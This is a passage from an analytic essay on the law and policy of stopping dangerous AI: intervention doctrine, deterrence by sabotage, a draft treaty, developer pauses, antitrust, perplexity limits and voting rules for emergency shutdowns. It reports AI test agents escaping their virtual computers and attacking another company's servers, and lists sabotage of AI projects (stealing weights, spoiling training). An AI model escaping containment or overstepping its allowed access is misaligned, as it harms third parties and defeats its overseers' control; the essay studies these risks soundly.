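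Some NATO members avoided giving a general legal justification, perhaps because they did not want others to use it. Belgium went further than most when Yugoslavia sued it before the International Court, defending the bombing as humanitarian intervention and, as a fallback, pleading necessity. The Court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on whether necessity can excuse force.

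An independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham concluded in 2000 that the intervention was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not approved it, but the commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had run out and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. This verdict excuses the governments that broke the rule without changing the rule, so the next government to act alone can't be sure that others will excuse it too.

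Canada then sponsored another commission, led by the former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans and the Algerian diplomat Mohamed Sahnoun, to replace such guesses with criteria. Its 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, argued that each state must protect its own people and that outsiders may step in if it is unwilling or unable to do so. Military intervention had to meet six tests:

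- Just cause: large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing is happening or likely.
- Right intention: the main purpose is to end the suffering.
- Last resort: there are reasonable grounds to believe that milder measures would fail.
- Proportional means: the intervention is as small, short and mild as the purpose allows.
- Reasonable prospects: it is likely to succeed and unlikely to make matters worse.
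- Right authority: the intervening states seek the Council's authorisation first.

The report's examples of just cause included natural or environmental catastrophes that a government cannot or will not deal with. These are closer to an AI emergency than the massacres the commission mainly had in mind. But the doctrine protects people from failures of their own government, while A would be protecting its own patients from something in another country. The report's approach to a Council that does not decide is more useful to A.

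The commission asked the permanent members not to use their veto where their vital interests were not involved. If the Council rejected a proposal or failed to deal with it in a reasonable time, states could turn to the General Assembly, or to a regional organisation that would seek the Council's approval afterwards. The commission did not endorse action by a single state, but it warned that if the Council failed in "conscience-shocking situations", concerned states "may not rule out other means". With this warning, the commission predicted what states would do but stopped just short of permitting it.

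Governments adopted only part of this scheme at a UN summit in 2005. They limited the responsibility to protect to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and agreed to take collective action through the Council, case by case. They left out the tests for using force and the warning about other means. An AI accident would not normally involve any of those four crimes, so A could not rely on the version governments adopted.

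### Whether criteria license the powerful

Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America distrusted the idea from the beginning. In 2000 a summit of developing countries had rejected "the so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention". Only states with strong armed forces can intervene in this way, and none will do so against a nuclear power. Written criteria may therefore help strong states make attacks on weak ones look legitimate. Russia claimed to be protecting civilians when it invaded Georgia in 2008. In 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. NATO's bombing then helped rebels overthrow the government, which Russia and China said went far beyond the mandate.

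Defenders of the criteria reply that powerful states intervene anyway. Without agreed criteria, a government can call any war a rescue, and critics can answer only with their own opinions. With agreed criteria, critics can ask whether the government tried milder measures first and whether its force was proportionate. Evans used the criteria this way to argue that Russia's case for invading Georgia failed. On unequal treatment, the commission answered that being unable to intervene in every case is no reason never to intervene.

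The reply is more convincing on whether criteria help refute false claims than on whether they restrain states. Criteria made Russia's claim easier to refute, but they did not stop the invasion. They restrain a powerful state only if someone can examine its evidence and impose consequences for a false claim. In the hospital case, by contrast, A may be a small country with good evidence but no ability to reach C's servers. Permission to act alone would be of little use to it without technical help.

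### Deterrence by sabotage

All these arguments concern harm that has begun or is close. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang say they think powerful states would act much earlier. They consider a state racing to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The state could dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Either prospect gives the rivals a reason to disable the project before it is finished.

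A state that understands this may decide not to start. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that helped to deter nuclear war. It describes MAIM as the default, because states need no treaty for it and only have to recognise the position they are in. It also sets out a ladder of measures, from the mildest to the most severe:

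1. Espionage against developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights, secretly spoiling its training or making its chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, or the deletion of code.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, including attacks on many data centres and threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

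Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states would rarely need physical attacks. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault. But a hidden attack only delays a project, and it does not deter anyone who mistakes it for bad luck. They also say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, so a state must eventually reveal enough of its abilities for rivals to believe the threat, and rivals can then repair the weaknesses it planned to use.

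International law gives a state little support for most of this ladder, though it has no general ban on peacetime spying. From covert sabotage upwards, a state would be interfering in another country before any harm had occurred, based on the kind of apprehension that failed as a justification in the Danube case. Bombing a data centre to prevent a future superintelligence would stretch even Webster's formula, since the attacker would usually have had months to deliberate. MAIM is better understood as a prediction of how states will act than as a claim that the law permits them to do so.

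As a strategy, it has a different weakness, an unclear red line. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk, but a developer cannot check its plans against another government's private belief. The paper's most specific candidate for a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. In the paper's example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, ten years of development would fit into one.

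A recursion may not have an obvious starting date, though, because companies hand over research to AI gradually. Even Anthropic relied on expectations about future models when it declared that its own threshold for automated research had been met. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement with much less information.

Progress is also hard to see from outside. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a regime based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can sabotage them. Satellites can find a large data centre, but it looks much the same from above whether it is being used to serve customers or to train a new model. A government that cannot tell the difference may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

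*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI may eventually improve surveillance and computer security so much that covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working. States would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that no developer can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. This supports their claim that a determined rival could always stop a project, but the danger remains because a missile strike would be an act of war.

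In a later essay answering critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended deterrence as the best option available and argued that it can work without a perfectly sharp line or complete knowledge of a rival's projects. The history of nuclear deterrence partly supports them, since the superpowers also left some of their red lines vague. But vagueness is more dangerous under MAIM, because a state has to strike first, based on its own estimate of what a computer program will become, whereas a nuclear power threatened to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice.

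The original paper had already suggested ways to reduce the uncertainty. Rivals could explain to each other what each rung of the ladder means, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They could also install joint off-switches and allow inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a project breaks the rules. These proposals are sensible, but most require the negotiated agreements that MAIM was supposed to do without.

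### A treaty that writes the conditions down

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and do not expect governments to sign it soon.

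The draft replaces the vague red line with a ban on any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, slightly less than developers needed for near-frontier models in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. States must also keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility.

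Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they set numerical limits that they call best guesses. Because a numerical limit only approximates the danger, the draft treats any unauthorised training run above it as an attempt to build superintelligence. An accused state could not defend itself by claiming that its large model was meant for weather forecasting, unless the treaty's technical body had approved an exception.

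If a state or a company breaks these rules, any party may respond with a "Protective Action". This can be a cyberattack, the seizure of chips or a military strike. The draft sets conditions:

- There is credible evidence that someone is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the rules, or imminently intends to.
- The action is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the party must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.
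- The party limits harm to civilians where practical, and does not use the action to seize territory or change a government.
- It publishes a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, at once or as soon as security permits.
- It stops when the treaty body certifies that the activity has ended, when the chips have verifiably been surrendered or destroyed, or when it concludes that the threat is over.

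These conditions resemble the 2001 commission's tests, but the draft does not separately require that the action be likely to succeed. The draft is far more specific than MAIM about when an attack must end. The researchers say they made the threat explicit because deterrence is central to the agreement, and because a written power is easier to limit than an implied one.

The draft lets a party act without waiting for a shared body. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, can order an inspection if both agree. The inspected state must then open the site within 24 hours. An accused party must acknowledge the accusation within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the two Council members disagree, there is no inspection, but the other parties keep their right to act. Deadlock therefore favours intervention, much as it favoured the return of sanctions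 under snapback.

The Council reviews each action afterwards and can impose penalties if it was unnecessary or disproportionate. But the Council decides by consensus, and the draft does not clearly exclude a member from judging its own conduct, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The old objection that criteria give powerful states a licence to act applies strongly here, since the two states best able to carry out an attack would also control the review.

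The draft also has a legal problem with states that do not join. Members can consent in advance to actions on their own territory, which would remove many sovereignty disputes. Non-members have not consented, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. To justify force against them, the draft claims that self-defence under Article 51 may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly. This reading of Article 51 is much broader than most governments accept.

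The draft's precedents are Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states sometimes sabotage a technology they fear, but not that the law allows it. Many international lawyers considered the 2025 strikes illegal.

Writing down the conditions would not make MAIM stable either. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that a state might still race for superintelligence if it thought it could finish before the others stopped it. If the others doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the treaty and join the race. To make such a race harder, the draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The state remains open to attack after it leaves.

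A milder form of enforcement might avoid some of these disputes. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes proposals under which the parties jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that each can halt development by withholding its key. Finke does not assume that such a system will exist, and without it he expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

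A similar switch could help in the hospital case. If C had agreed to let other states suspend agents on its servers during an attack, A could stop them without hacking those servers, and nobody would need to decide whether necessity excused the hacking. C would have to trust A not to use the switch in a trade dispute. It would probably insist on a written condition for using the switch, a short time limit on each suspension and a review by someone other than A.

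## May a developer act alone?

In the hospital case, the company that built the agents could not stop them. Suppose one of its engineers then finds a flaw in the hosting company's servers that would let her delete every copy of the agents within minutes. Using the flaw would still be a crime in most countries, even though she understands the agents better than any government does and her employer caused the trouble.

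A developer's right to act alone depends mainly on whose property the action affects. The developer can hold back its own unfinished work almost at will. It can usually switch off a model that customers are using, though it may have to compensate them. It has hardly more right than a stranger to interfere with computers that belong to someone else.

### Holding back its own work

None of the AI laws described so far requires a company to train or release a model. Company law also gives directors discretion to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. American courts rarely overrule directors who informed themselves and had nothing personal to gain, so a shareholder who sued over a pause would probably lose.

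Contracts can make a pause expensive. A developer often pays for reserved computing power even if it trains nothing, and it may have promised a partner a new model by a certain date.

A company with public shareholders must also avoid misleading them about its plans. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The company told investors in its prospectus that its chief executive's call to slow down "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Less than two weeks after trading began, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. Nothing prevented the delay, but a listed developer has to justify a pause to investors as well as to its own safety staff.

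### Switching off a model that others rely on

Developers' terms of service usually let them suspend a customer or a whole service for security reasons. Business contracts may also promise that the service will work for, say, 99.9 percent of each month, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime. A developer that exceeds that limit typically owes a credit on the customer's next bill, which is a small cost for a company that has lost control of its agents.

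The harder cases involve people who could be hurt by the shutdown. If an ambulance service uses a model to sort emergency calls and the developer shuts it down without warning, a patient's family might argue that the developer was careless to cut off everyone when it could have disabled one function. Anthropic showed in June that a developer can withdraw its models from all its customers in one evening, but it was obeying a government order, which is easier to defend to a customer than the company's own judgement.

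A developer can reduce this problem by writing the tripwire into its contracts. Customers would then know which events will lead to a shutdown, and could keep an older model or a human team ready to take over.

A developer can shut down only the copies of a model that it controls. If a cloud company hosts the model for its own customers, the developer may need that company's help. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model, and the developer cannot use a contract to recall it.

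### Following an escaped agent onto someone else's computer

The main American statute on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally enter a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to send commands that intentionally cause damage without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment of a program or of the availability of data, so deleting an escaped agent could count as damage. The Act has an exception for law enforcement agencies but none for a company removing its own software. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is similar, and a good motive is no defence under it.

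The engineer might plead necessity, as a state can, but she could not be sure that a US federal court would accept the defence. In 2001, the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may accept it at all when the statute does not provide for it.

The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019, would have let victims of hacking, including private companies, enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack, after notifying the FBI. It would not have let them destroy other people's data, and it never passed.

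There are good reasons for the ban. Attackers often work through computers they have taken over, so the machine that seems to be attacking may belong to another victim. A hurried deletion can crash a server that people need. A developer also has an interest in erasing evidence of its own mistakes. If OpenAI had entered Hugging Face's servers in July to remove its agents' programs, Hugging Face's staff would have seen a second intrusion by the company responsible for the first, and could not have known what OpenAI had deleted.

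The developer still has several lawful options:

- It can stop the agents' jobs on its own computers and revoke the accounts and access keys it issued to them.
- It can warn the victim, and supply the network addresses, file names and stolen passwords that the victim needs to find the agents.
- It can ask the hosting company to suspend the account the agents are using. Hosts generally reserve the right to cut off customers who attack others.
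- It can ask the police or a court to act.

If the agents' model runs on the developer's computers, revoking access stops every agent, because none can choose its next step without the model's output. Any malicious program an agent has left behind may keep running. Revoking access does not stop an agent that has copied the model's weights to a rented server, so the developer must then rely on the server's host to stop it.

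If the hosting company asks the engineer to remove the agents and gives her an account to do so, she is no longer legally an intruder. A developer and the main cloud companies could agree on this permission beforehand, with limits on what the engineer may access or change.

The police route can work even when the owners of the affected computers do not respond. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a court warrant to delete hackers' hidden access programs from hundreds of computers in the United States running Microsoft's email software. Many of the owners learned of this only afterwards. A similar warrant could cover an escaped model, but somebody would have to prepare the evidence and find a judge while the model was spreading. An American warrant would also give no clear authority over servers abroad.

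### Does a lone pause make anyone safer?

A developer clearly may hold back its own work, so the dispute is over whether pausing alone does any good. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It also complained of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards. Twelve days earlier, it had acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow the release of its models.

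Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On those figures, a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. For a pause of this length, the risk of losing to a domestic competitor is therefore a stronger objection than the risk of losing to China, although politicians cite China more often.

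In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, does not want to give up AI's benefits, and believes that developers can build it safely. Anthropic had also cited less careful rivals when it dropped its promise to pause.

This objection is strong for some dangers and weak for others. If the danger is that somebody will build a system that improves itself beyond human control, one company's pause only delays that company. But if the danger is that a company's own agents will escape during a test, stopping the test removes that danger whatever competitors do. If OpenAI had ended the ExploitGym run on 27 June and not restarted it, no rival could have undone the benefit to Hugging Face.

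The company also learns during a pause. In September OpenAI's test agents found previously unknown ways out of its virtual computers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have revealed little about those dangers. Current models can do both, and he thought an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. That is much longer than any developer has paused alone, and he wanted to gain the time by coordinating with others.

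Amodei's other reason for acting first is that competitors may copy a good example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safeguards, and that its safeguards are still far from adequate.

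There is some evidence that developers copy each other's commitments. When Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's, OpenAI soon promised the same. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators quite the access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

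Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, suggested a less drastic step than a pause. He doubted that research would slow down but thought companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would protect people from misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from an unreleased model.

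Anthropic's newest rule covers internal use more directly. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The rule has a condition, a response and a time limit, and competitors could adopt it with a modest sacrifice. Amodei describes it as experimental and a small first step.

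### Pausing together

If everyone pauses at once, nobody falls behind. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out how developers might do this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails a set of tests pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers are told about the capability and pause related work.
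4. The developers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

For example, a developer might find that its new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. It would stop work on the model and notify its competitors, who would stop training models that might have the same ability. All of them might resume once they could reliably block such advice.

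Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes developers pause:

- Each developer decides for itself, and public pressure is the only thing holding it to the scheme.
- The developers sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions.
- The developers hire the same auditor to test all their models, and agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find a dangerous capability.

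The voluntary version is the easiest to start, but companies can also abandon it most easily. An agreement is firmer, but it depends on companies reporting results that could stop their own work. A shared auditor helps because the company that failed a test no longer decides whether to disclose it. The auditor could also tell the other companies to pause without sharing details that would help them build the same capability. A legal duty also covers companies that refuse to sign, but it takes longer to create and normally applies only within the jurisdiction that imposes it.

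Any version of the scheme that makes everyone pause also makes a false alarm more harmful. A company that is behind may welcome a false alarm, since it would gain time to catch up. The scheme therefore needs tests that developers trust and a clear way to end the pause.

### Whether an agreement to pause is a cartel

American competition law gives companies another reason to hesitate. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to produce less is one of the clearest examples. Managers can go to prison for violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If the leading developers agreed to release nothing for six months, prosecutors or a customer could call it a restriction of output, whatever the motive.

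In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a public-safety defense of an agreement among competitors. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price because it thought cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors may not defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers could argue that their case is different because they would be agreeing on a safety test, not on prices. But that argument gets weaker the longer the pause lasts and the more it affects which products customers can buy.

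OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how serious the legal risk of cooperating on safety is. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that lawyers had warned of a possible breach of competition law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, but Lehane thought it unnecessary. They may have different kinds of cooperation in mind, since sharing methods for testing models is fairly safe legally but agreeing on when to train or release them is not.

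InfoCom quotes Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI company, as saying that the leading laboratories could use strict safety rules to stay ahead. A maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring did something similar in the 1980s. It packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with its supporters, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of the association's code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the company was not immune from competition law. An AI standard would be easier to defend if small developers helped to write it and an independent body applied it.

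Developers can reduce the legal risk in several ways. A developer can decide independently to match a rival's pause, which involves no agreement, and parallel action alone is not illegal. Developers can jointly ask Congress for a law, because the right to petition the government protects them. They can also describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, although a favourable answer would not stop customers from suing.

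The government could also organise the pause itself. The Defense Production Act has allowed it to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and give the participants a defence against competition claims. It used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Alaga and Schuett's legally required version of the pause would remove most of the difficulty, because companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves to pause.

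### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter offers an unusual alternative to a pause. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

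The promise addresses the fear behind most arguments against pausing, that a careless company will overtake a careful one. The second-placed company stops competing so that the leader has time to be careful. But OpenAI decides whether the rival is careful enough and how likely it is to succeed. The charter also assumes that one project is clearly ahead. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so each can argue that the others should assist it. Competition lawyers would also need to look closely at any case-by-case agreements to stop competing.

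### The proposals of late 2026

Developers' proposals from autumn 2026 are less drastic. Amodei's September essay set out three steps: each company admits embedded evaluators; companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress; and democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting progress. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second were "legally challenging" and needed government support.

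However, Amodei argued that companies should voluntarily set standards together without waiting for legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In his November essay, he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and pacing of the most advanced development.

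Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more technical proposal in his 22 November essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted developers to agree not to cross shared limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average these logarithms, and drop the minus sign. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

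Small changes in a model's test score can accompany large changes in what it can do. On OpenAI's current test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A later OpenAI model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The typical probability a model gives the right token was about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 and 47 percent at a score of 0.76, and it would be about 50 percent in the range where Pachocki expects the new abilities.

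Pachocki admitted four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. The score does not correspond to any task people care about. It misses improvements made after pretraining, especially step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller gains in the score will bring larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

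The third weakness is serious for a tripwire. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, despite being almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have detected little of the progress made in those years.

Comparisons between companies are also difficult because each divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two equally good models read the same file and the logarithms add up to 1,000 for each. A model that splits the file into 1,250 tokens scores 0.80, while one that splits it into 1,500 scores 0.67. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested dividing the total by the number of bytes in the file instead, which is the same for every model.

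Microsoft tried the measure on its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test data with permission, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because the two companies divide text in the same way. But the test data come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot check the results without OpenAI's permission. thezvi urged Anthropic to publish its scores too, but suspected that legal restrictions on companies that have just sold shares might prevent this until mid-December.

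Even with a perfect measure, the tripwire would be incomplete. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki set no first limit or date. As an example of a milestone that would allow the limit to be crossed, he gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He did not say how to measure such a milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

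OpenAI adopted the idea in its 30 November post, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They argued for limits on superintelligence because even a system that shares human goals could escape human control if nobody understood it. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with its ability to monitor the model. OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

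| Proposal | Who has agreed | What a developer should do if others refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them | Admit them anyway, as Anthropic undertook to do |
| Common standards and a slower pace | The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call in general terms | Take voluntary steps, such as Anthropic's delay, and press for a law |
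| Publishing perplexity scores | OpenAI and Microsoft have published some | Publish anyway, as OpenAI did |
| A common limit based on perplexity | OpenAI's leaders support it; Microsoft has endorsed the publication of scores | There is no limit yet for a developer to observe alone |
| Limits on superintelligence relative to people | OpenAI proposes them | Never build superintelligence if that means giving up human control |

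The last answer in the table comes from OpenAI's pledge, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. OpenAI thinks every leading developer should be willing to make the same pledge. Amodei has similarly promised that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Neither promise depends on competitors, but each company would have to recognise for itself when its promise applied. thezvi objects that Amodei has not explained how he would discover that he was wrong. Altman calls OpenAI's limits "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

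## When do fixed tripwires do better than judgement on the day?

Someone deciding whether to stop an AI system can mistakenly stop a harmless one or let a dangerous one run. Fixed tripwires and judgement on the day each lead to both mistakes, but in different proportions. Tripwires do better when people can describe the danger in advance, observe it quickly and undo the response easily. Judgement does better when the danger is new, or when stopping the system would itself do serious harm.

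OpenAI's rule to stop any research model that reaches the internet, for example, will also stop some models whose connections are harmless, and it won't catch a model that does damage without the internet. An experienced engineer might get both cases right if she is awake and watching.

Tripwires have a clearer advantage in reducing delay. People deciding on the day have to establish what has happened and then argue about whether it justifies a stop. A tripwire settles the second question beforehand. OpenAI had no such rule on 27 June 2026, when its staff let the compromised test continue.

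A tripwire can also make a stop more legitimate. Governments and companies that agree on a condition in advance don't know whose system will meet it, so they have less reason to bend it in their own favour. An official can act legitimately without a tripwire if the law gives her the power and a court can review her decision, but she has to win people's trust during the dispute.

Fixed tripwires also help a duty officer resist pressure to delay. If an executive asks the officer to wait until after a product launch, "the rule requires us to stop" is a stronger answer than "I think we should stop", but only if the executive can't rewrite the rule that week.

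### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which several people can each take a step that affects everyone. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. The most optimistic judgement therefore decides the outcome for all of them, which the philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

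In their model, a step has a true value V, which is negative if the step does harm. Each actor estimates V with a random error. If F(x) is the probability that the error is below x, the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful step for a good one is p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of N independent actors does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the harm equals one standard deviation of the error. Then p is about 16 percent, and the chance that somebody takes the step is about 50 percent with four actors and 58 percent with five, even though nobody is selfish and the estimates are right on average.

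The same reasoning applies to emergency action. Suppose five national AI safety institutes can each shut down a model. Each sees an emergency in 10 percent of cases where there is none, and misses 30 percent of real ones. When there is no emergency, the chance that none raises a false alarm is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. If any institute may act alone, a false intervention therefore happens in 41 percent of those cases. All five miss a real emergency only 0.3^5 of the time, or 0.2 percent.

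| Rule | False intervention when there is no emergency | Failure to act in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 41% | 0.2% |
| Two must agree | 8% | 3% |
| Three must agree | 0.9% | 16% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 83% |

If all five institutes must agree, one hesitant institute can block a necessary shutdown. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because whoever is most pessimistic about acting now decides for everyone. The UN Security Council veto is one of their examples.

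The best rule depends on how common real emergencies are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the institutes receive 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real. Requiring two institutes to agree instead of three causes about 69 more false interventions and catches about seven more emergencies. This is worthwhile if missing an emergency is more than about ten times as bad as a false intervention. Letting one institute act alone causes another 312 false interventions and catches only one or two more emergencies, so a miss would have to be about 220 times as bad. A miss may easily be that much worse than needlessly pausing one test for ten minutes, but it probably isn't that much worse than needlessly shutting down a model that hospitals use.

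### Five opinions based on one test

These figures assume that the institutes make their mistakes independently. In practice, they may all read the same developer's report or run the same test. If all five follow one test with the error rates above, they always vote the same way, so every voting rule gives 10 percent false interventions and 30 percent misses. A unanimous vote is then no stronger evidence than a single vote.

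If the institutes follow a shared test half the time and judge independently the other half, requiring three to agree gives about 5 percent false interventions and 23 percent misses. Both rates are worse than the 0.9 and 16 percent in the table, where the institutes always judge independently. A vote is therefore more useful if one institute examines the developer's logs, another the victim's network and a third the model itself.

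A tripwire reduces the curse by replacing each institute's own standard with a shared test. If any institute may act alone, but only when the agreed test is positive, false interventions fall from 41 to 10 percent, but misses rise from 0.2 to 30 percent. Using one common tripwire therefore makes sense only if the test is good, or if people have another way to act when it fails.

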